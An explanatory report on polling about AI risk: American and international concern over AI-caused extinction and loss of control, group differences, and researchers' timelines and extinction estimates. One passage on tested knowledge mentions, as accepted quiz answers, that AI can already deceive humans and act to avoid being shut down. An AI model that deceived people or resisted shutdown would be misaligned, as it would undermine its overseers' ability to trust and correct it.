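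Suppose that 25% of adults are liberals, 35% are conservatives, and 40% are neither. Concerned liberals and conservatives would then make up about 31% of all adults. For the total share concerned to have stayed at its 2024 level of 36%, only about 13% of the rest could be concerned. That is hard to believe, so the total has almost certainly risen since late 2024. If the rest were as concerned as they had been in 2023, the new total would be roughly half of all adults, about four points above its 2023 level. That increase is far smaller than a comparison of headlines would suggest.

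The 45% from spring 2026 doesn't belong in this series because YouGov worded that question differently, so it can't show whether concern had already recovered before the summer's news.

Other repeated questions are about AI in general. They mostly show less change:

- In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). The figure had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and had barely moved since, although Democrats and Republicans had shifted in opposite directions.
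- A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 73% worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, as Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, report.
- Annenberg found no significant change between its two waves of interviews in the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative.
- Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026.

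Only Quinnipiac's comparison spans the events of early September, and it is about people's own daily lives. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but chance alone could produce a three-point rise between samples of that size. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so a lack of publicity can't explain why the rise was so small.

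An Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September points to a faster change. Its headline, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), suggests that the news affected some measures. No pollster appears to have published answers from all adults to the same extinction question just before and just after Coxon's resignation, so the effect of that fortnight on fear of extinction is unknown.

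### AI compared with other causes of extinction

People who are concerned about AI wiping out humanity may be more concerned about other threats. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (about which two-thirds each of respondents were concerned), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). One in ten respondents was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, which included an alien invasion.

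Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose one threat over others. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and estimated that only 4% of American adults would pick AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, the most common choice. AI ranked below all four of the other named threats, including an asteroid impact and a pandemic.

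The 4% counts only people's top choice, so it excludes anyone who thought nuclear war even slightly more likely than a rogue AI. From 14 to 16 August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes from a longer list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%).

Respondents in the 2025 poll could choose more than one cause, so the rise from 4% to 16% doesn't show that four times as many people had come to see AI as the main threat. Without the "don't know" answers, the percentages add up to 208%, and 90% of respondents chose at least one cause, so those respondents chose 2.3 on average. AI received about 8% of all the choices, but that isn't comparable with the earlier 4% either, because the two lists differed and a second or third choice means less than a first.

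Both results help in interpreting the large totals. Nearly half of Americans may be concerned that AI will end the human race when a pollster asks about AI alone, but most name nuclear weapons when asked what is most likely to end it.

### Human misuse or autonomous AI?

A person can also fear AI without fearing that it will escape human control. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

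Quinnipiac made respondents choose between two fears, so its poll shows which one more people picked, but not how many people have each fear. CBS asked about them separately a couple of weeks earlier and found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Quinnipiac's 33% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans dismiss the danger of autonomous AI.

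Misuse understandably comes first, since criminals already use AI and superintelligence does not yet exist. Rethink Priorities found something similar in 2023. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it in daily life, and expecting extinction was less strongly linked to such worry. The group suggested that job losses and other social harms may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity, even for people who think extinction is possible.

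The two fears also overlap in the extinction questions. Quinnipiac asked about human survival without specifying whether the threat would come from the machine or its owner. Since 73% were concerned about survival and 52% were more worried about human misuse, at least 25% of adults gave both answers. Some of them may have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist with a very powerful AI that followed orders.

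## Which groups in the American public worry most?

Democrats feared extinction from AI more than Republicans did in autumn 2026, and women were warier of AI in general than men. Differences by age are less clear because polls from the same summer contradict each other. Disliking AI doesn't reliably predict fear of superintelligence, since some groups with fairly favorable views of the technology are unusually afraid of losing control of it.

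### Party

In ABC's poll of 9 to 13 October 2026, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans, The Pulse of NH reports. The same month, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

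Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel on 10 and 11 June. It found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, and that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. With about 350 people in each party, the margin of error on these gaps is roughly ±7 points, so the parties may not differ, whereas ABC's 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

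In the four months between the two polls, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and President Trump called the warnings a hoax, which could have made AI a partisan issue. The AP-NORC poll was taken after those events, and most Democrats and Republicans in it still agreed that keeping AI under human control was important, although the same respondents disagreed about how fast AI should be developed.

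Democrats and Republicans also differed on regulation well before the summer. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July the figures were 80% and 58%. ABC asked much the same question in October and got 80% and 54%. The gap was between 22 and 26 points in all three polls, including around the time when the AI Policy Institute found almost no partisan gap on its control measures.

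How far the parties differ depends mostly on the type of question. An off switch sounds like it has no downside, and more than four in five people in both parties want one, which leaves little room for a gap. Asking whether the government has done enough prompts people to judge Trump, and asking about speed may do the same, since he has opposed slowing down.

The AI Policy Institute's own data support this explanation. Its report calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls. But AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the detailed results of the same survey, contains two wider gaps. In one, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans said the government should focus on reviewing AI for safety rather than helping companies develop it quickly. The other, also 12 points, was on whether advanced AI needed a review like the one for new drugs. Republicans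 were more supportive, by 65% to 56%, when the question described safety testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Perhaps they were backing their own administration while some Democrats were reluctant to trust it.

The date of a poll matters more for fear of extinction. On a question YouGov has asked repeatedly, liberals were much more concerned in September 2026 than in 2023, while conservatives' level of concern had hardly changed. Ideology isn't the same as party, but a gap between Democrats and Republicans on extinction is probably fairly new too.

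Republicans were the more fearful party in one poll from early 2026. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers a survey, conducted between 28 February and 2 March, of 1,004 registered voters drawn at random from a voter file. It found that 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 58% of Republicans and 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of the sample, 48% of the other voters were that concerned.

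Yet Republicans liked AI more than Democrats did. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of it, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. A person can enjoy using a chatbot and still suspect that later AI systems will take over.

YouGov found the opposite party pattern in the same few weeks as the first Fox poll. Between 18 February and 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question didn't name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. "Taking control" is also a different fear from extinction, and it may worry conservatives more, though nobody seems to have tested why.

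By autumn, the extinction questions all leaned the same way, though by different amounts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's mid-September results by how people voted in 2024. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

### Age

Most recent polls find that young adults are the most negative about AI, but the AI Policy Institute found that they were the least concerned by a wide margin. The table also includes a 2024 YouGov survey and a web survey of 2,519 adults from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026).

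| Poll | Dates | Answer | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | AI will have a negative effect on society | 31% (under 65) | 48% (65 and over) |
| Eom and colleagues | 7 to 16 October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57% (18 to 25) | 44% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March 2026 | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 53% (18 to 29) | 32% (65 and over) |
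| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 41% (18 to 34) | 73% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026 | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 47% (18 to 29) | 30% (65 and over) |
| ABC, in The Pulse of NH | 9 to 13 October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |

The 2024 result is easier to explain, because young people have changed their minds since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 thought so, compared with 40% of all adults. By 2025, young adults were more likely than adults overall to think so (36% against 31%), and by 2026 the gap had widened (47% against 39%).

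That doesn't help explain the AI Policy Institute's result, because Annenberg began its second round of interviews only five days after the institute finished. Differences in the age bands don't help explain it either, since adults aged 30 to 49 were also more negative than the over-65s in both of Annenberg's surveys.

The institute polled likely voters, and young people who vote may not be typical of their age group. But a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters found that those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want slower, more careful AI development. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, worry about AI had also risen 13 points among young voters in two years, compared with 7 points overall.

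Careless answers are another possible explanation, since people on opt-in panels sometimes click through a survey for the payment. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks, but some careless respondents may have passed. Two of the six answer options counted as concern, so someone clicking at random would register as concerned a third of the time. If the true figure for young respondents were 56%, the average for all voters, about two-thirds of them would have had to answer at random to lower it to 41%. That is not believable, although a smaller number could explain part of the gap.

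The wording probably explains some of it too. The institute asked people to weigh their excitement against their concern, while the other pollsters asked for a judgment about society or the country. An older person can feel uneasy about AI and still expect the country to cope, and a student can be excited by a new model but think it bad for society. But wording alone seems unlikely to explain why the institute's youngest group was the most excited (26%, compared with 12% of the oldest) while Annenberg's youngest were the least likely to expect a positive impact (11%, compared with 21%).

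The contradiction therefore remains partly unexplained, and it extends beyond one pollster. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll called Generation Z the most pessimistic about AI and jobs. Two months later, CBS News (2026) reported that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. A pollster could learn a lot by asking the same sample both kinds of question.

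Young people seem no more afraid of superintelligence than older people, and may be less afraid. In the institute's poll, 77% of voters under 35 wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of AI, compared with 84% of all voters. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette found that people under 35 made up 39% of those willing to let superhuman AI go ahead on current terms, while those opposed tended to be older. That survey predates some of the recent souring on AI among the young. Much of their dislike of AI could be about jobs, creative work or the environment rather than extinction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for environmental protection, almost twice the share of those over 65.

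### Gender

Women are more worried about AI than men, and the polls agree more on this than on age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Eom and colleagues found a smaller difference, with 51% of women and 45% of men calling AI very or extremely risky for society.

The gender difference extends to superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette reports that women made up 55% of the adults who opposed building it on current terms, and men made up 66% of those in favour. If women are 51% of adults, about 69% of women and 59% of men were opposed, and about 11% of women and 22% of men were in favour. Similar shares of women (66%) and men (68%) expected someone to develop the technology, so women's greater caution doesn't come from thinking it is nearer.

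People can oppose superhuman AI without fearing extinction, and the accounts of the ABC and Politico polls don't break down their extinction results by gender. Greater worry also doesn't always lead to support for a particular policy. When the AI Policy Institute asked about government testing of AI for national security risks, 64% of men and 55% of women were in favour. Women were hardly more likely than men to oppose it, but more of them said they weren't sure (22% to 14%).

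### Education

How risky people think AI is varies very little with education. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48% of people with no more than a high school education called it very or extremely risky for society, as did 48% of graduates. The two groups differed far more on industry funding for AI research, which 39% of the less educated group supported, compared with 61% of graduates. Graduates apparently see the same risk but expect more benefit, which would fit the slightly higher ratings they gave AI's benefits.

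Opposition to superhuman AI doesn't seem to vary much between groups either. According to Bryson Gillette, opponents have about the same mix of education as adults overall. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, compared sixteen worries about AI in October 2025 and concluded that concern was spread broadly across society.

Income may matter more. In Fox's March poll, 59% of voters in households earning less than $50,000 were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control of humans, seven points above the average. Fox's April poll found that most voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI. These comparisons don't account for other differences between poorer and richer voters, such as age, health and trust in institutions.

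### AI use

People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's June and July polling, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Still, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Using AI could make people more comfortable with it, or people who dislike AI could avoid using it. Annenberg's two rounds of interviews can't show which explanation is right. The share of non-users who expected a negative impact from AI rose from 46% to 54%, but non-users also grew from 16% to 21% of adults. Some of the new non-users may have been former users who had already come to dislike AI. Each round included only about 200 non-users, so chance could also explain the rise.

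Familiarity with AI isn't enough to make a generation like it. In the summer survey, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those over 65, yet the younger group was more negative.

Fear of extinction may follow the opposite pattern. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were much more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them. ChatGPT had been out for only months, so frequent users were unusual, and many had probably read warnings about AI. The pattern could have weakened or disappeared now that a third of adults use AI heavily. But the 2023 result is a good reason not to assume that Annenberg's cheerful heavy users don't worry about superintelligence.

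### Claimed and tested knowledge

YouGov found in late 2024 that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Only 12% of the sample, about 130 people, claimed that much knowledge. This implies that about 34% of everyone else were concerned. The 15-point gap between the two groups is slightly larger than chance would readily produce in groups of this size.

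Self-rated knowledge is weak evidence because people are bad at judging what they know. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate their knowledge of AI, then tested them on whether AI can already do each of sixteen things. Among those who got at least twelve right, 45% described their knowledge as basic and 35% as working knowledge, so at most 20% could have called it advanced or expert. Among those who got seven or fewer right, that maximum was 28%, though this includes people who weren't sure how to describe their knowledge.

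Claimed expertise may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. Bryson Gillette found that younger men were especially likely to rate their knowledge as advanced. Self-described experts' views were closer to those of low scorers than high scorers, with both self-described experts and low scorers relatively open to letting technology companies guide development. This openness is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that people who claim to know a lot are more afraid, although someone could fear extinction and still oppose restrictions, perhaps because they want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

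Tested knowledge is better evidence, and it is associated with more fear. High scorers were much more likely than low scorers to consider possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, with middle scorers in between. The same order appeared when Bryson Gillette asked about AI becoming impossible to control (77% of high scorers, 66% of middle scorers and 52% of low scorers).

But the test score partly measures alarm about AI, because respondents earned a point for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and another for knowing that it can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes these things has a reason to fear more powerful systems. Fewer than half of adults got either question right. Two questions out of sixteen are unlikely to account for differences this large, but a fairer comparison would leave them out. High scorers were also older and more educated than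 other adults, and the published figures don't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of age.

Working in technology seems to make little difference. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% to 45%), because fewer were unsure.

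## How does concern differ between countries?

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. The broadest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi found in *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries. The most common answer was "equally concerned and excited" in 15 of the countries and "more excited" in none.

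South Korea seems to be among the more hopeful countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, as were 19% of those who had heard only a little. The median for all adults across 25 countries was 16%.

The polling firm Ipsos gets much more positive results with a different kind of question. Its AI Monitor surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average, 52% were excited about products and services that use AI and 53% were nervous about them. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Ipsos let them report both. Someone who is excited but slightly more worried would count as excited in the Ipsos survey and as concerned in Pew's.

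AI also ranks fairly high among people's worries about the future. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson note in *AI becomes a top global concern* that this put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

None of these results is about superintelligence. Someone in Greece who is concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of scam calls or their children's homework. In early 2026, Republicans in the United States liked AI more than Democrats did but were more afraid of it taking control. A ranking of countries by fear of superintelligence could therefore look quite different from Pew's.

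### Loss of control

Few surveys have asked people in several countries about AI escaping human control. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of published polls, had collected 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control from ten countries by August 2025. On average, 62% of respondents expressed concern on these questions. Agreement averaged 49% for questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, and 28% for questions about the size of the extinction risk, though the questions about its size covered only two countries. American polls from 2026 also found more fear of losing control than of extinction. The averages mix different countries and wordings, so they can't show where people are most afraid.

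Politico's poll from mid-September 2026, which asked Americans about AI destroying humanity, also covered five other countries, with 12,407 respondents in total. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report based on the news agency TASS, gives the share of people who saw risks in uncontrolled AI development as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. With about 2,000 respondents per country, the margin of error on the difference between two countries is roughly ±3 points, so Britain and Germany probably differ, but Britain and the United States may not.

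It's unclear exactly what these figures measure, because the report doesn't quote the question. It calls Spain the least fearful of the six countries, but its figure for Spain, 39.8%, is the share who wanted AI development to continue. Perhaps Politico asked everyone whether development should continue, and the other percentages are the shares who wanted it slowed or stopped.

A survey in Russia gave a clearer result. The polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control as it develops further were "more likely justified" or "more likely exaggerated". According to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, 59% called the fears justified (18% definitely and 41% probably), 31% called them exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to answer. Because the question offered both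 views, acquiescence bias can't explain the 59%.

Concern in Russia rose with age. Among people aged 18 to 29, 49% thought the fears were justified, compared with 55% of those aged 30 to 44, 62% of those aged 45 to 59, and 68% of those over 60. The 19-point gap between the youngest and the oldest would be hard to explain by chance, even if only 250 respondents were under 30.

Poushter and colleagues found that older adults were also more concerned in most of the countries they studied. The gap was large in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. It was small in the United States, and several American polls since then have found that young adults were more negative than older ones. The views of young Americans may therefore not reflect what young people think elsewhere.

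### Britain and Australia

British polls vary almost as much as American ones. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) presents polling by YouGov. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence and is active in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* gives further results, which Perrigo first reported in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (2025).

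The table also draws on the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, and on *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) by The Policy Institute at King's College London. Two more polls come from news reports. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* covers a survey by Opinium, and TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* covers one by Censuswide.

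| Source | Date | Sample | View, in brief | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | 2024 | UK adults | Trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea | 21% |
| Slashdot | Reported February 2025 | 2,344 adults | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| ControlAI | 2025 | British citizens | Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| The Policy Institute at King's College London | 16 to 22 April 2026 | 2,000 people aged 16 and over | "I am afraid of AI" | 41% |
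| LBC | September 2026 | UK adults | Pause the most powerful AI until safeguards are stronger, or stop it | 37% pause, 18% stop |
| TechRadar | Reported October 2026 | 2,000 adults | AI is a "threat to humanity" | 19% |

The 73% and the 60% both come from YouGov's work for ControlAI, and the wording probably explains the difference. A person could favour halting "quick" development but be happy with slow development, which a ban would also stop. ControlAI also had a stake in the result. Still, the 2024 survey had already found only 21% in favour of trying to build superintelligence, when 40% didn't know that leading laboratories aimed to do so.

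Britons seem to distinguish between superintelligence and AI research in general. A ban on new AI research was the only policy in the 2024 survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one. That can be consistent with the later majority for banning smarter-than-human AI, since a ban on all new research would also stop work on medical software and better translation.

In Censuswide's October 2026 poll, 19% of Britons called AI a threat to humanity, which is surprisingly low given the wave of warnings from AI researchers a few weeks earlier. The poll was mainly about how much control people would give to AI agents, and only 9% of respondents said they weren't worried about AI at all. "Threat to humanity" was probably one of several worries on a list. If so, the other 81% don't necessarily think humanity is safe, and many of them may have been more worried about fraud or privacy.

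The 41% who were afraid of AI in April may have been thinking mostly about work. In the same King's College survey, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 22% expected AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest. The researchers didn't ask about extinction or loss of control. When they asked people to choose between letting companies develop AI as fast as possible and regulating them closely even if this slowed development, 66% chose regulation and 13% chose speed.

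An Australian survey shows how much such forced choices can simplify people's views. For Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), researchers first included the option of a balanced approach to regulation that would keep people safe and also enable innovation, and this was the most popular choice. When they offered only strict or minimal rules, 69% chose strict rules. That figure is useful to Minderoo, which is campaigning for safer AI, but many of those people would have preferred something milder. Only 9% of respondents had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute.

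Comparable national polls from China, India and Japan are much harder to find. Politico's figures for France, Germany and Spain can't replace a survey of the whole European Union.

### Why might countries differ?

National income alone doesn't explain the Pew results well, although one common explanation is that people in fast-growing economies hope AI will make them richer, while people in wealthy countries fear losing what they have. Brazil is far poorer than the United States or Australia but about equally concerned, and South Korea is rich but fairly enthusiastic.

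Expectations about the economy are a better-supported explanation. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook across the 30 countries it surveyed. But hopeful people may give hopeful answers about both AI and the economy, so the link doesn't show that growth causes enthusiasm. A stronger test would compare attitudes to AI with actual growth rates and check whether attitudes change when growth does.

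Low trust in government is a more promising explanation for American concern. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54%, and the share reached 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. People who think nobody competent is in charge of a powerful technology would plausibly find it more alarming.

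Something similar may have happened within the United States. Between 2023 and 2026, Democrats became more worried about AI than Republicans, and midway through that period a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. But people could also distrust their government on AI because they already fear AI, or they could take their views of both the government and AI from the politicians they support. A handful of countries at the extremes also can't show how closely trust and concern are related across the others.

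Exposure to AI explains differences between individuals better than differences between countries. In many countries, Poushter and colleagues found less concern among people who were online almost constantly. The gap was particularly large in Greece, where 20% of these users were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of everyone else. Some of that gap must be due to age, since young Greeks are less concerned and presumably online more.

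The most concerned countries are about 16 points above the median. Even if internet use caused the whole 32-point gap, the share of people online almost constantly would have to differ by 50 percentage points between two countries to produce a difference that size. The explanation also predicts less concern than there is in the United States, which has many internet users and AI companies. Regular use of AI doesn't always remove concern either. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries, which are mainly about privacy and trust.

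There is little evidence on whether media coverage explains national differences. Almost a quarter of Britons told Opinium in September 2026 that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern around the same time. These results suggest that news can affect people within a country, although people don't always know why they changed a habit. Pew found large differences between countries more than a year earlier, so the autumn's news can't have created them. A proper test would measure coverage in each country and compare it with opinion there.

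Some of the differences may come from how often people answer "don't know". King's College compared its British results with an Ipsos poll of 1,085 Americans from January 2026. In the American poll, 35% agreed that AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those lost, compared with 28% of Britons. But 24% of Britons answered "don't know", twice the American share. Among people who gave an opinion, 40% of Americans and 37% of Britons agreed. Excluding "don't know" answers also shrinks the gap on whether AI will lead to more efficient use of natural resources, from ten points to three.

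Leaving out the "don't know" answers doesn't always narrow the gap between the two countries. Britons were much more likely than Americans to expect AI to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable (52% to 36%), and that gap widens without those answers. Different firms also ran the two polls, and one may have made "don't know" easier to choose.

Awareness affects Pew's comparison in a similar way. Pew found that a median of 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI. Those people are unlikely to have a view on whether it is more worrying than exciting, so a country with many of them could appear relaxed about AI.

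### Translation, online samples and frank answers

Translation would be a problem even if pollsters asked about superintelligence everywhere. In Chinese, for example, the word for "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" (*zhineng*) is also the word for "smart" in "smartphone", so a literal translation of "superintelligence" might suggest an advanced gadget. Russian Field avoided this problem by describing the danger instead of naming the technology. Pollsters who want to compare countries could similarly translate a full definition, then ask a few people in each country what they think it means.

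In countries where many people lack internet access, online surveys mainly reach more educated people in cities. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were more likely to be concerned in about half of the countries they surveyed, and that people who used the internet less were more concerned in many of the countries surveyed. Online polls would therefore tend to understate concern, probably most in poorer countries. This could explain some of the enthusiasm that Ipsos finds in emerging economies. It may also affect the Russian survey, especially its figure for people over 60.

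People living under authoritarian governments may also hesitate to give pollsters critical answers. Russian Field's question mentioned neither the government nor any company, and most respondents called the fears justified, so this was probably a smaller problem there than in a poll about regulation. Questions about trust in government are more affected. Where criticising the authorities is risky, people may report high trust in the state's ability to control AI partly out of caution, so low concern there would be weak evidence that trust reduces fear.

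## How do AI researchers, forecasters and company staff compare with the public?

AI experts are more hopeful than the public about jobs and about AI's overall effect on society, and they usually expect faster progress. But they don't seem much less worried about extinction. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, about half put the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 10% or more. Some staff at leading AI companies give much higher figures, though the ones who speak publicly may not be typical.

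### When researchers and forecasters expect advanced AI

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its main forecast concerns a lower standard than superintelligence, called "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers together gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047. AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That survey's date was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. In the 2016 survey it was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

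Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when, in 2019, a separate team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, their joint forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The largest jump in the AI Impacts series came between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every *occupation* could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*. The gap had been even wider in 2023. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The public gave similarly inconsistent answers when one pollster asked about superhuman AI in general and another about AI doing a scientist's job, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent this problem.

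The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, it asked about software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at 80% of them by 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

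All three groups seem to have expected progress to slow sharply. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the public expected 3 hours. If either rate of growth continued, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. These are medians from separate questions, so no single respondent necessarily held both views, but the gap between 2027 and 2037 is large.

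*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts by the institute's experts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected. The two differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

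In a more recent online survey, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers directly about superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 5.9% thought AI far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields already existed. A further 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

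The same researchers thought human-level AI (AGI) was much closer. Two-thirds thought it already existed or would exist within five years. Even if the sample were random, which it probably isn't, its margin of error would be about ±10 points.

### Researchers' estimates of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Portfolio reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3% in 2024.

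The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The mean is the better measure of how far opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them change their answers.

AI Impacts also tried other wordings. One asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and another about either outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, answers to all versions were similar in 2023, with a median of 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the rest. The higher figure is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and extinction by one route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves.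 Still, this looks like the same mistake the public makes when it worries more about a specific catastrophe than about the end of humanity in general.

Across all three versions in 2024, the 1,489 responses had a mean of 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

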